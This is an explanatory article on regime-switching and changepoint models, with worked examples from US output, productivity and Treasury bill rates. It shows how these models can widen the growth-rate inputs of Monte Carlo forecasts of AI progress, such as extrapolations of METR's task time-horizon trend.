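# Regime-switching and changepoint models for setting the inputs of AI forecasts

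## Why a fitted trend leaves out the chance that it changes

Regime-switching and changepoint models are statistical models for time series whose behaviour changes between periods. Economists use them for quantities such as national output and interest rates. A regime is a period in which a trend keeps the same parameters, and a break (also called a changepoint or structural break) is a date when those parameters change, usually the slope. These models matter for AI forecasts because many of those forecasts extend a past growth rate for years without allowing for a break.

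Many such forecasts use the Monte Carlo method. The forecaster writes down a model, such as a formula that turns a starting value and a growth rate into a date, and gives each uncertain quantity in it an input distribution, which is a probability distribution over its possible values. A computer draws one value from each input distribution, calculates the answer and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of answers is the forecast. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, describes the method as the propagation of distributions through a mathematical model. If the model uses a single growth rate throughout each run, none of the simulated futures contains a break.

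*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a Monte Carlo forecast of when AI will automate AI research, takes only some of its parameter values from data. The rest are what the forecasters call "intuitive guesses". For growth rates, forecasters usually set the input distribution by fitting a straight line to past data.

### The line and its error band

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year follows a straight line once one plots its logarithm against time. The forecaster therefore fits

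$$\log y_t = a + bt + e_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the quantity at time $t$, $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the slope and $e_t$ is the scatter around the line. With natural logarithms, the quantity multiplies by $e^b$ per unit of time, and its doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fitted such a line to the time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes with 50% success. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, they found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4-fold a year. If that rate continued for five years, the time horizon would grow roughly 450-fold, with the ends of the interval giving about 195-fold and 2,050-fold.

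Kwa and colleagues produced this band by resampling their task families, tasks and test runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The band's width reflects only how much the slope varied between these refits, each of which was a single straight line. If the pace halved on the day after the last data point, five years would bring growth by a factor of about 21, roughly a ninth of the band's lower end. The band assigns no probability to this outcome, because no refit could have produced it.

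When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a time horizon of one working month, their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that this interval left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work, and that these made up most of their uncertainty.

One can build a more cautious band and still keep a single slope. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

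$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the log cost, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. Shocks no longer cancel out around a line. They accumulate, so forecasts get worse with distance even if the forecaster knows $\mu$ exactly. If the forecaster has to estimate $\mu$ and the size of the shocks from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

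$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. With twenty yearly changes, the expression is about 7 at five years and about 17 at ten. The band widens quickly, but the model still assumes that $\mu$ is the same in every year, past and future.

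Farmer and Lafond also give the best argument for not worrying about changes in trend. Using only the data before each forecast date, they made 6,391 forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester fibre. Each forecast used a window of only five yearly changes and looked up to twenty years ahead. After they allowed for correlation between neighbouring shocks, the errors fitted their formula well. Several of the series contained clear breaks, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make the method fail. Pooling data from many technologies can therefore make a forecast band about wide enough without any model of breaks. But it doesn't show how likely a break is in one particular series in the next five years, or what would follow it.

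A prediction interval is a range meant to hold a future value with a stated probability. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) reviewed evidence that these intervals are too narrow on average. One reason Chatfield gives is that the underlying model may change, either slowly or suddenly, as in the 1973 oil crisis. Chatfield also describes a comparison by the statistician David Draper of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to predict the 1990 oil price. None of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the predictive variance was uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part that an analyst counts.

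*Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on the statistics blog Hyndsight, reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a common family of models, contained only 71% to 87% of later values. The post names four sources of uncertainty: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. Standard intervals generally include only random error, so the other three all contribute to the shortfall. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring areas such as computer chips, but that it assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

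### Three ways to let the slope change

A Markov-switching model lets a series move back and forth among a few regimes. In the simplest version (Hamilton, 2016, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*), an economy is either in expansion or in recession, and each regime has its own average growth rate. Forecasters can't observe the regime directly, so they infer it from the growth figures and a table of fixed transition probabilities $p_{ij}$, the chance that regime $j$ follows regime $i$. The next regime depends only on the present one (Song and Woźniak, 2020, *Markov Switching*). The model's forecast is a mixture of the forecasts for each regime, weighted by the regimes' probabilities. This suits a series that returns to earlier conditions, as economies do.

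Changepoint models are for series that don't return to earlier patterns. Ang and Timmermann, writing about financial markets, likewise distinguish changes that recur, such as recessions, from changes that are unique. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007), the series gets new parameters at each break, independent of the old ones. The algorithm tracks the time since the last break, called the run length, which either grows by one step or drops to zero with each new observation. Because the time of the last break is uncertain, the model makes a forecast for every possible run length, using only the data since that supposed break, and averages the forecasts, weighted by the probability of each run length. The result is a predictive distribution, which is the distribution of future values after averaging over uncertain parameters and possible breaks. A forecast many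 steps ahead must also allow for future breaks.

The hazard is the probability per unit of time that the present regime ends, given that it has lasted so far. If $P(g)$ is the probability that a regime lasts exactly $g$ periods, the hazard at age $\tau$ is $P(\tau)$ divided by the total probability of lasting $\tau$ periods or longer. It may rise with age, as one might expect when a trend nears a physical limit, or it may fall. If it is constant, a trend that has held for twenty years is no more likely to end this year than one that began last year. Forecasters can use a hazard model without the other parts of a changepoint model. In each Monte Carlo run, the computer draws a break date from the hazard, draws a new slope, and continues the trend from there. Choosing the hazard is the hard part. *BLAST* (2025), a paper on detecting changes in streams of images, recommends basing it on prior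 knowledge of the system if there is any, and otherwise suggests a constant as a natural choice. Adams and MacKay used constants in all their examples, such as an average of one break per 250 trading days for share returns and one per 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters.

### A quantity that doubles every year

Suppose that a quantity doubles every year, but that at the start of each of the next five years there is a 15% chance that its pace halves for good, to one doubling every two years. The fixed trend gives growth of $2^5 = 32$ times over the five years. With the 15% hazard, there are six possible outcomes, depending on whether and when the pace halves. If it halves at the start of year three, for instance, two years at full pace and three at half pace give growth of $2^{3.5} \approx 11.3$ times. The probability of that outcome is $0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.15$, or about 11%.

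| Pace halves at the start of | Probability | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15.0% | 5.7 times |
| Year 2 | 12.8% | 8 times |
| Year 3 | 10.8% | 11.3 times |
| Year 4 | 9.2% | 16 times |
| Year 5 | 7.8% | 22.6 times |
| No break | 44.4% | 32 times |

The trend forecast of 32 times is still the most likely single outcome, but its probability is now only 44%. The median is about 22.6 times and the mean about 20.5. The median would stay at 32 for any yearly hazard below about 13%, so a forecaster who reports only medians could add a 12% hazard and see no difference in the result.

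### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The 15% in this example is a prior, a probability the forecaster assigns before seeing the new data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true. The forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the data.

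Suppose the same quantity grows by a measured 1.5 times in its first year, between the 2 times of the old pace and the 1.4 times of the slower one. Measurements are noisy, so either pace could have produced this reading, but suppose it is three times as likely under the slower pace. The prior odds of a break were 15 to 85, so the posterior odds are 45 to 85, a probability of 35%. Now suppose the second year's reading is also 1.5 times. Before using it, the forecaster has to allow for a new 15% chance of a break in case the old pace had survived the first year, which raises the probability from 35% to 44%. The second reading then raises it to 71%. Two slow years make a break probable but do not prove it, and a forecaster who had started from a 2% hazard would still give it a much lower probability.

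### Four questions about breaks

It helps to ask separately whether a break occurred in the past, how often breaks occur, how large they are, and which way they go, because the same data can provide good evidence on one of these questions and almost none on another.

Data are most useful for determining whether a past break occurred. Each further observation on either side of the suspected date makes it easier to tell whether one slope or two fits better, as in the two-year calculation above.

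How often breaks occur is much harder to estimate, because the relevant sample is the number of breaks, not the number of data points. For example, a ten-year series might contain exactly one break, and a forecaster might be considering two hazards, 5% and 15% a year. The likelihood of one break in ten years is 0.32 under the lower hazard and 0.35 under the higher. A forecaster who began with even odds would end with 48% on the lower and 52% on the higher, having learned almost nothing from ten years of data about which is right. But the chance of no break in the next five years is 77% under the lower hazard and 44% under the higher. The average over the posterior is 60%, which depends mostly on which two hazards the forecaster chose to consider.

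The size of a break is usually given as the new slope divided by the old. Each past break provides one example of this ratio, and a recent break provides a poor one because few observations have followed it. For the same reason, Adams and MacKay's forecasts become less certain immediately after a changepoint.

Predicting whether a break will speed up or slow down the trend may depend more on argument than on counting past breaks. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would more likely speed up their trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also includes some forces that speed the trend up and others that slow it down. If each break in the five-year example is equally likely to halve the pace or double it, the median returns to 32 times, the same as the fixed-trend forecast, but the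 mean rises to about 149 times. Roughly half of that mean comes from the 7.5% of futures in which the pace doubles in the first year.

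## US output and productivity: growth that switches between regimes

The best-known Markov-switching model has one regime for expansions and one for recessions. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, fitted it to quarterly US real gross national product, a measure of output adjusted for inflation, from 1951 to 1984.

### The growth equation and the transition matrix

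Let $y_t$ be the percentage growth of output in quarter $t$, and let $s_t$ be the regime in that quarter. The growth equation is

$$y_t - \mu_{s_t} = \phi_1\,(y_{t-1} - \mu_{s_{t-1}}) + \dots + \phi_4\,(y_{t-4} - \mu_{s_{t-4}}) + e_t.$$

Here $\mu_{s_t}$ is the regime's average growth rate and $e_t$ is a random shock. The $\phi$ coefficients let an unusually good or bad quarter affect the four that follow. Hamilton estimated average growth of about 1.16% a quarter in expansions and −0.36% in recessions, with a shock standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points. He used only the growth figures, without any recession dates, and suggested that the model could be used to define recessions objectively.

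The transition matrix gives the probability of each regime in the next quarter:

| | Expansion next quarter | Recession next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion now | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Recession now | 0.245 | 0.755 |

The expected length of a regime follows from its staying probability $p$. A regime that has just begun lasts at least one quarter. It lasts at least two with probability $p$, at least three with probability $p^2$, and so on. Adding these up gives

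$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Expansions therefore last $1/0.095 \approx 10.5$ quarters on average, and recessions $1/0.245 \approx 4.1$ quarters. A fixed probability of staying in a regime means a constant hazard of leaving it.

### Updating the probability of a recession

Since nobody observes the regime, the forecaster keeps a probability for it and updates it each quarter with Hamilton's filter. The example below uses Hamilton's estimates but drops the $\phi$ terms. Including them would mean tracking the regimes of the current quarter and the previous four together, which makes 32 combinations, but the arithmetic for each is the same.

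Suppose that the probability of recession is 10% this quarter. Before the next growth figure arrives, the forecaster applies the transition matrix. A recession next quarter can come from a recession that continues or an expansion that ends:

$$0.10 \times 0.755 + 0.90 \times 0.095 \approx 0.161.$$

The figure then shows that output shrank by 0.5%. This is close to the recession average of −0.36% and more than two standard deviations below the expansion average of 1.16%. If the shocks are normally distributed, the probability density at −0.5% is 0.510 in a recession and 0.051 in an expansion, so the figure is about ten times as likely in a recession.

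Bayes' rule combines the two pieces:

$$\frac{0.161 \times 0.510}{0.161 \times 0.510 + 0.839 \times 0.051} \approx 0.66.$$

One bad quarter has raised the probability of recession from 10% to 66%, and a second quarter at −0.5% would raise it to 92%. Growth of 0.4%, midway between the two averages, is equally likely in either regime, so it would have left the probability at 16%.

The filter uses only data up to the quarter in question. Once later figures are available, the forecaster can revise the probability for each past quarter. These revised probabilities are usually much closer to 0 or 1, which can make a switch look more obvious than it was at the time.

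### From probabilities to a forecast

After the first bad quarter, the forecaster applies the transition matrix to the 66% chance of recession and gets 53% for the next quarter. The predictive distribution for growth is therefore a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on −0.36% with a weight of 53% and one centred on 1.16% with a weight of 47%. The mixture has a mean of about 0.35%. Its standard deviation is about 1.08 points, compared with 0.77 within either regime, because the forecaster doesn't know which regime will apply.

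The economy's current regime matters less for forecasts further ahead. The gap between the recession probability and its long-run value of 28% shrinks to $0.905 + 0.755 - 1 = 0.66$ times its previous size each quarter, so less than 4% of it remains after two years. By then the forecast for quarterly growth is close to the long-run average of 0.74%, whichever regime the economy is in now.

The level of output, however, never recovers. If an economy is in recession today, its expected growth next quarter is $0.66 \times 1.52$ points lower than if it were in expansion, the quarter after that $0.66^2 \times 1.52$ points lower, and so on. These differences add up to about 3%, so Hamilton reported that a typical recession goes with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output. The loss is permanent partly because the model has no phase of unusually fast growth in which the economy catches up.

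### Why seven recessions are enough

Every number in the transition matrix depends on how often the economy left each regime. By the usual dating, seven US recessions began between 1951 and 1984, so the sample contains about seven exits from expansion and seven from recession. The standard error of an exit probability estimated from $N$ exits is roughly the estimate divided by $\sqrt{N}$, which for seven exits is 38% of the estimate. Hamilton's standard errors were about 0.04 for the expansion's exit probability of 0.095 and about 0.10 for the recession's 0.245, or around 40% of each estimate.

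That isn't very precise, but it's enough to show that expansions typically last a few years and recessions about one. The two growth rates are easier to estimate, because every expansion adds more quarters of data on the same average. This works only if the expansions of the 1950s and the 1980s were the same regime, which the model assumes. That assumption is fairly safe for business cycles.

### Searching for a break in productivity

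Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, also alternates between faster and slower growth, but each phase lasts much longer. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) gives US averages of 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5% from 1973 to 1996, 2.9% for the next ten years and 1.6% for the fifteen years to 2022. Policymakers were slow to notice the slowdown of the early 1970s and overestimated how fast the economy could grow without causing inflation. Many economists blame this mistake for part of that decade's inflation.

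The classic tool for checking whether a series has broken is the Chow test, in which the analyst names a suspected break date in advance. The analyst fits one equation to the whole sample, then fits separate equations to the data before and after the date. Splitting the sample always improves the fit, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The statistic is

$$F = \frac{(SSE_{\text{whole}} - SSE_{\text{split}})/k}{SSE_{\text{split}}/(n-m)},$$

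where $SSE$ is the sum of squared errors, $k$ is the number of parameters that may change, $n$ is the number of observations and $m$ is the number of parameters in the split model. If $F$ exceeds a critical value, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed.

Analysts usually see a kink in a chart and then test for a break there. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, argued that ordinary significance levels then overstate the evidence for a break. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level on a series with no break have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance is lower for a search over dates, but it's still well above 5%.

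The analyst can correct for having searched for a break date by calculating the statistic at every candidate date and comparing the largest with critical values that the econometrician Donald Andrews derived for such a maximum. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lectures on forecasting, gives a 1% critical value of 12.16 when one parameter may change, compared with 6.63 for a date fixed in advance. A break that looks very strong at a date picked from a chart may therefore be unremarkable once the test accounts for the search.

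Even the larger critical values can be too lenient. In his lectures, Hansen ran the search on an equation for US GDP growth from 1960 to 2011, with seven parameters free to change. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72. But when he simulated many series with no break, about 11% of them produced a statistic this large, so the evidence was no longer significant. The best estimate for the date of the supposed break was the end of 1980, but one method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982 and another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011.

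Hansen recommends leaving out candidate break dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, because estimates from very short segments are unreliable. In a fifty-year sample, that excludes the most recent seven and a half years. The standard search therefore has little power to detect a recent change in trend, which is the kind forecasters most want to know about, although special tests exist for breaks near the end of the sample.

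Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied these methods to productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing. His series was the monthly growth of industrial production relative to average weekly hours from March 1947 to April 2001, according to the data set's documentation, *US Labor Productivity*. Jimeno, Moral and Saiz (2006), in *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth*, report that he found strong evidence of two breaks, around 1973 and around 1996–97. Their own estimates for US GDP per hour gave much the same dates.

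Jimeno and colleagues reached this conclusion even though their tests disagreed. When they searched the US series for a single break, the largest test statistic was too small to reject a constant growth rate. Tests that allowed for several breaks found at least one. The results probably differed because the two changes in growth went in opposite directions. If a series grows fast, then slowly, then fast again, splitting it at any single point leaves fast and slow years mixed in at least one of the two pieces, so the average growth rates of the pieces differ less than those of the regimes.

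### Kahn and Rich's model of trend productivity

A break test can date a change in growth, but it doesn't estimate how long the new rate will last. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) uses this argument to support a regime-switching model, and builds one for US productivity with data from 1947 to mid-2002.

The main obstacle to detecting shifts between regimes was noise. Quarterly productivity growth, at an annual rate, averaged 2.2% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, while the gap between fast and slow regimes was only about 1.5 points. That gap is well under half the size of a typical shock, whereas in Hamilton's model it is twice the size. If quarterly figures were independent and the average before the shift were known exactly, it would take about 27 quarters, nearly seven years, for a shift of 1.5 points to reach two standard errors.

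Kahn and Rich addressed this by adding other series. In standard growth theory, technical progress drives output per hour, real pay per hour and consumption relative to hours worked, so all three should grow at the same rate in the long run. Kahn and Rich modelled them with a common trend that switches between a high-growth and a low-growth regime. A fourth series, hours of work with its own trend removed, helped separate the business cycle from the trend. Unlike Hamilton's model, theirs allowed the economy to recover from recessions, so a downturn need not lower the trend.

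With only productivity and hours, the model put the probability of high growth at about 50% in 2002, after six years of faster growth. Adding the other two series raised it to 97%. But the four-series model also gave more false alarms. Using data only up to each date, it put the probability of high growth at 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992. With later data included, these fell to 10%, 8% and 5%.

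The model also took time to detect the speed-up of the late 1990s. With data up to the end of 1998, the probability that the economy was then in the high-growth regime was 0.69. With data up to 2002, the probability for the same quarter was above 0.95. This test somewhat overstated how quickly the model could detect a switch, because Kahn and Rich used revised data and parameters estimated from the whole sample. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, their follow-up from November 2006, repeated the exercise with the official figures published each August. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998 and was close to its hindsight value by 1999, within two years of a switch that Kahn and Rich now dated to 1997. Many economists were still arguing then that the gains were cyclical.

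The model handled the next switch less well. In late 2005, weak growth in pay had raised its probability of a return to low growth. Officials then revised the pay figures upward, and in the November 2006 article Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm and put the model's probability of low growth below 5%. Kahn and Rich (2011) later explained in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* that in mid-2007 the model indicated a slowdown had begun in 2004. The 2005 warning had therefore been correct, and the low-growth regime was already about two years old when the November 2006 article appeared.

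Official revisions caused most of this reversal. Between June and August 2007, new estimates lowered growth over the previous three years, and the probability of low growth since 2004 suddenly became high. In August 2011, a single release with weak figures and further downward revisions raised the probability of low growth from about 0.4 to 0.9. A filter's probability allows for random shocks around the trend, but it is calculated as if the latest published data were correct. A forecaster who treats a reading of 5% as a 5% risk is therefore leaving out the chance that past data will be revised.

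### Readings from 2024 to 2026

*Productivity Remains in Decade-Long Growth Slump* (2018), the New York Fed's June 2018 update of Kahn and Rich's model, still found productivity in the low-growth regime. In the Cleveland Fed article, Kahn and Rich estimated trend growth of 1.3% a year in the low regime and 3.0% in the high one. Using data to the third quarter of 2024, they put the probability of high growth at 41%. Three months earlier the model had still pointed to low growth. The change again came mainly from a data revision, which raised productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year and raised growth in pay and consumption by more. They estimated the model's parameters only on data up to 2019 because the pandemic figures were so extreme.

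The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a different regime-switching model with data to the end of 2025. The probability of high growth was 57% when estimated from labour productivity and 21% when estimated from total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment and other inputs that workers use. The gap is consistent with a boom in AI investment, because new data centres and software raise labour productivity, or output per worker, before the economy gets more output from the same total inputs.

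The economists then reran the model with data ending in 1997, early in the computer boom. Both probabilities were rising, with labour productivity giving the stronger signal, but neither was conclusive. They took the resemblance to 2025 as grounds for cautious optimism. This is fairly weak evidence, because they chose a rise that was followed by a boom. No boom followed the rises of 1977, 1986 and 1992 in Kahn and Rich's model. Weighing the evidence properly would require knowing how often an inconclusive rise leads to a long period of fast growth, and the postwar record contains only one clear case.

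### What two or three switches can settle

The same shortage affects the transition probabilities. Kahn and Rich (2003) estimated that the probability of staying in a regime from one quarter to the next was 0.989 for high growth and 0.984 for low growth, which implies expected lengths of about 23 and 16 years. Their sample contained one exit from each regime, the slowdown of the early 1970s and the speed-up of the 1990s. With one exit, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 100% of the exit probability. Their standard errors were close to that, at 0.012 on an exit probability of 0.011 for high growth and 0.014 on 0.016 for low growth.

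For a ten-year forecast made during a high-growth regime, one standard error in either direction changes nearly everything:

| Staying probability of high growth | Expected length | Chance of lasting ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.977 (one standard error lower) | 11 years | 39% |
| 0.989 (the estimate) | 23 years | 64% |
| 1 (just under one standard error higher) | no end | 100% |

Uncertainty about the regime matters much less over one year. In 2002, Kahn and Rich forecast productivity growth of 2.75% for the quarter a year ahead, and about 3.1% if the regime was certain not to change, so the possibility of a switch lowered the forecast by only about a third of a percentage point. The high-growth regime ended within about three years. Based on the estimated probability of staying in the regime, the chance of it ending that soon was about 12%.

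A few more switches can change the estimates without making them reliable. If we treat the switch dates as known, the best estimate of a regime's expected length is the total time spent in it divided by the number of times it has ended. By 2002, the US had spent about 31 years in high growth with one exit, and about 24 years in low growth with one exit. Seventeen more years of quarterly data, to the end of 2019, added one more switch and brought the totals to about 34 years in high growth with two exits, and 39 years in low growth with one. The estimated length of high growth therefore fell from 31 years to 17, and that of low growth rose from 24 to 39.

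A forecaster in 1990 would have been worse off, because the low-growth regime had never ended and a count of exits would have given an exit probability of zero. A filter that starts with a zero probability of leaving a regime can never detect an exit, however fast growth becomes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by zero. To recognise the speed-up of the 1990s, the forecaster would have needed a positive exit probability from a source other than the count. Kahn and Rich didn't re-estimate their model at every past date because, they said, the transition probabilities would be impossible to estimate from a shorter sample with few or no switches. They did re-estimate it for dates back to 1997 and got similar results.

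A two-regime model also assumes that growth returns to rates it has had before. The Cleveland Fed article supports this for the US, where the two fast periods had similar slopes, as did the two slow ones. But Jimeno and colleagues found that productivity growth in Germany and Italy fell around the end of the 1970s and again in the early 1990s. A model with only two recurring regimes would have put the years after both falls in the same slow regime, even though growth was lower after the second.

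Productivity growth in a whole economy may return to an earlier pace because a new technology can take over when an old one is exhausted, much as computers and the internet lifted growth in the late 1990s. A single technology may recover from a temporary shortage of money or materials, but if it slows because its best method has reached a limit, there's little reason to expect the old rate to return. A model with two recurring regimes also can't predict a rate that has never occurred. If AI raised US productivity growth to 6% a year, Kahn and Rich's model would assign almost all probability to the high-growth regime and keep forecasting a return to about 3%. To give a new rate any probability, a forecaster needs regimes that don't recur and a prior for the next regime, as in the changepoint models that economists have fitted to Treasury bill rates.

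## US Treasury bill rates: forecasting with breaks still to come

Forecasting with a changepoint model requires a probability that the current regime will end and a distribution for whatever replaces it. In the early 2000s, economists worked out ways to estimate both. One of their test cases was the interest rate on US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government.

### Chib's one-way matrix

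Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, treated a changepoint model as a Markov-switching model in which most of the transitions are impossible. With three regimes, the transition matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} p_1 & 1-p_1 & 0\\ 0 & p_2 & 1-p_2\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row stands for the present regime and each column for the next. A series in regime 1 either stays there, with probability $p_1$, or moves on to regime 2. It can't skip a regime or return to an old one, whereas Hamilton's matrix for recessions lets the economy move back and forth between expansion and recession.

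This made it practical to estimate models with many breaks. Earlier methods compared every possible set of break dates, and a series of 606 months has about 66 trillion sets of six dates. With Chib's matrix, a computer can alternate between two easier tasks, drawing a plausible regime for each month given the parameters and drawing parameters given the regimes.

The 1 in the bottom corner of the matrix means the last regime never ends. This matters little when dating past breaks, but a forecast from the matrix would extend the latest regime forever, just as a fitted straight line extends its trend.

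### Learning about the next regime from past ones

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, replaced the final 1 with a probability that has to be estimated, and added further regimes after the end of the data. The details and figures here come from their 2004 working paper. Within each regime $j$, they modelled the bill rate $y_t$ in month $t$ as

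$$y_t = c_j + \phi_j\, y_{t-1} + \sigma_j e_t,$$

where $c_j$ is a constant, $\phi_j$ measures how strongly this month's rate depends on last month's, and $\sigma_j$ is the size of a typical shock. If $\phi_j$ is slightly below 1, the rate drifts slowly back towards an average level of $c_j/(1-\phi_j)$.

No data exist for a regime that hasn't begun, so Pesaran and colleagues assumed that every regime's parameters come from a common distribution. They estimated its centre and spread from the regimes already in the sample. If past regimes are similar, the spread is narrow and the next regime will probably resemble them, but if they differ widely, a break makes the forecast much more uncertain.

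They found seven regimes, with values of $\phi$ between 0.89 and 1.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. The common distribution for $\phi$ had a standard deviation of about 0.44, more than ten times as large. Most of this width came from their prior on the spread of $\phi$ across regimes, because seven regimes were too few to outweigh it. They reported that their results held for wider priors, but that a much narrower one pulled the estimates for the regimes closer together.

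The distribution is so wide that nearly half of it lies above $\phi = 1$, where the interest rate would diverge exponentially. Pesaran and colleagues therefore also fitted a version that ruled out these values, and its forecasts were almost equally accurate. For this series, past regimes gave a fairly good estimate of where the next regime would be centred, but the likely size of the break depended heavily on the prior.

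### Adding up the possible futures

To forecast $h$ months ahead, the model averages over the number of breaks that might happen in that time:

$$f(y_{T+h}) = P_0 f_0(y_{T+h}) + P_1 f_1(y_{T+h}) + P_2 f_2(y_{T+h}) + \dots$$

Here $T$ is the last month of data, $P_k$ is the probability of exactly $k$ breaks in the next $h$ months, and $f_k$ is the forecast distribution if $k$ breaks happen. The no-break forecast $f_0$ uses the parameters of the current regime. The one-break forecast $f_1$ draws new parameters from the common distribution and averages over the $h$ possible dates for the break. Two breaks can happen on $h(h-1)/2$ pairs of dates, or 1,770 for a five-year forecast.

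If every regime had a 1% chance of ending each month, the probability of no break would be $0.99^{12}$, or 89%, over one year and $0.99^{60}$, or 55%, over five. Over five years, the probability of exactly one break would be $60 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{59}$, or 33%, and the probability of two or more would be 12%. The common distribution therefore makes little difference to a one-year forecast but has almost half the weight in a five-year one.

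### Six breaks in fifty years

Pesaran and colleagues used the monthly rate on three-month bills from July 1947 to December 2002. They estimated the model on data up to December 1997 and kept the last 60 months to test its forecasts.

To choose the number of past breaks, they fitted separate models with zero to seven breaks. Adding breaks always allows a closer fit, so they compared the models' marginal likelihoods, which average the fit over all the parameter values that the prior allows and so penalise needless parameters. The model with six breaks received 82% of the probability, the model with seven received 18%, and the others received almost none.

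| Regime ended | Approximate length | $\phi$ | Typical monthly shock, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 10 years | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| July 1960 | 3 years | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| September 1966 | 6 years | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| October 1979 | 13 years | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| October 1982 | 3 years | 0.96 | 1.59 |
| July 1989 | 7 years | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Still under way in December 1997 | 8 years | 0.97 | 0.20 |

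The breaks are mainly changes in volatility. Shocks were about twelve times as large in the most volatile regime as in the calmest, while $\phi$ hardly changed. This matters when applying the results to a growth trend, where the question is usually whether the slope will change.

Each regime also has its own staying probability, and these too come from a common distribution. Pesaran and colleagues used a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of past months without a break and past breaks. The estimates were 28.5 and 0.83, so a new regime has a hazard of $0.83/(28.5+0.83)$, or about 2.8% a month.

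The regime under way in December 1997 had lasted about 100 months. Adding 100 months without a break to the imaginary record cuts the estimated hazard of a break to about 0.6% a month and gives a 27% chance of one in the next five years. But the formula in the working paper also adds one break, even though this regime hadn't ended. That raises the hazard to 1.4% a month and the five-year chance to about 50%. If the forecasts followed the formula, they gave new breaks nearly twice the weight they would get from a plain count.

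### Testing the forecasts

The test compared root mean squared errors, a measure of typical forecast error that penalises large misses most heavily.

| Forecasting method | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changepoint model with future breaks | 1.37 |
| Changepoint model without future breaks | 1.58 |
| Simple model fitted to the last five years | 2.00 |
| Simple model giving recent data more weight | 2.04 |
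| Simple model fitted to the whole sample | 2.06 |

Allowing for future breaks cut the error by 13%. The gap between the changepoint models and the simple ones is larger. Mixing data from old and new regimes can't explain all of that gap, because the last five years before the test lay within one regime. Pesaran and colleagues suggest that their approach works because it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of past regimes. This often improves forecasts from short samples, whether or not another break is coming.

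All 60 forecasts started from the same month, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent forecasts would be. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, and a separate analysis of the test period suggested a break at about that time. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was outside the middle 90% of the no-break model's forecast in 16 of 24 months, but never outside the same range for the model with future breaks. Over the full five years, the no-break model missed 21 months and the model with breaks missed 11, which means that in the first three years the model with breaks did worse, missing 11 of 36 months compared with 5. Its overall advantage came from a single fall in rates. A forecaster who expects breaks will do well when one occurs, so a fair test needs many starting dates, including some that no break followed.

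### The objection to a fixed number of breaks

Each model that Pesaran and colleagues compared requires a fixed number of breaks to have occurred before the data end. Koop and Potter (2004) showed in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models* that this requirement can distort the prior. Suppose a model requires exactly one break in the sample, but its hazard is low enough that the first regime would often outlast the data. The prior then moves all the probability of a break after the sample to the last possible date within it.

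Koop and Potter's example was the yearly number of serious coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In a one-break model, a prior that Chib had used put 76% of its probability on the last possible break date. The data outweighed this prior, because disasters became much less common around 1890. But when the model required two breaks, the estimated distribution of the second break's date had a large spike at the end of the sample, where forecasts begin. Averaging the one-break and two-break models under this approach gave a more than one in three chance of two or more disasters in the following year. Priors that spread the break dates more evenly gave a chance of about one in five.

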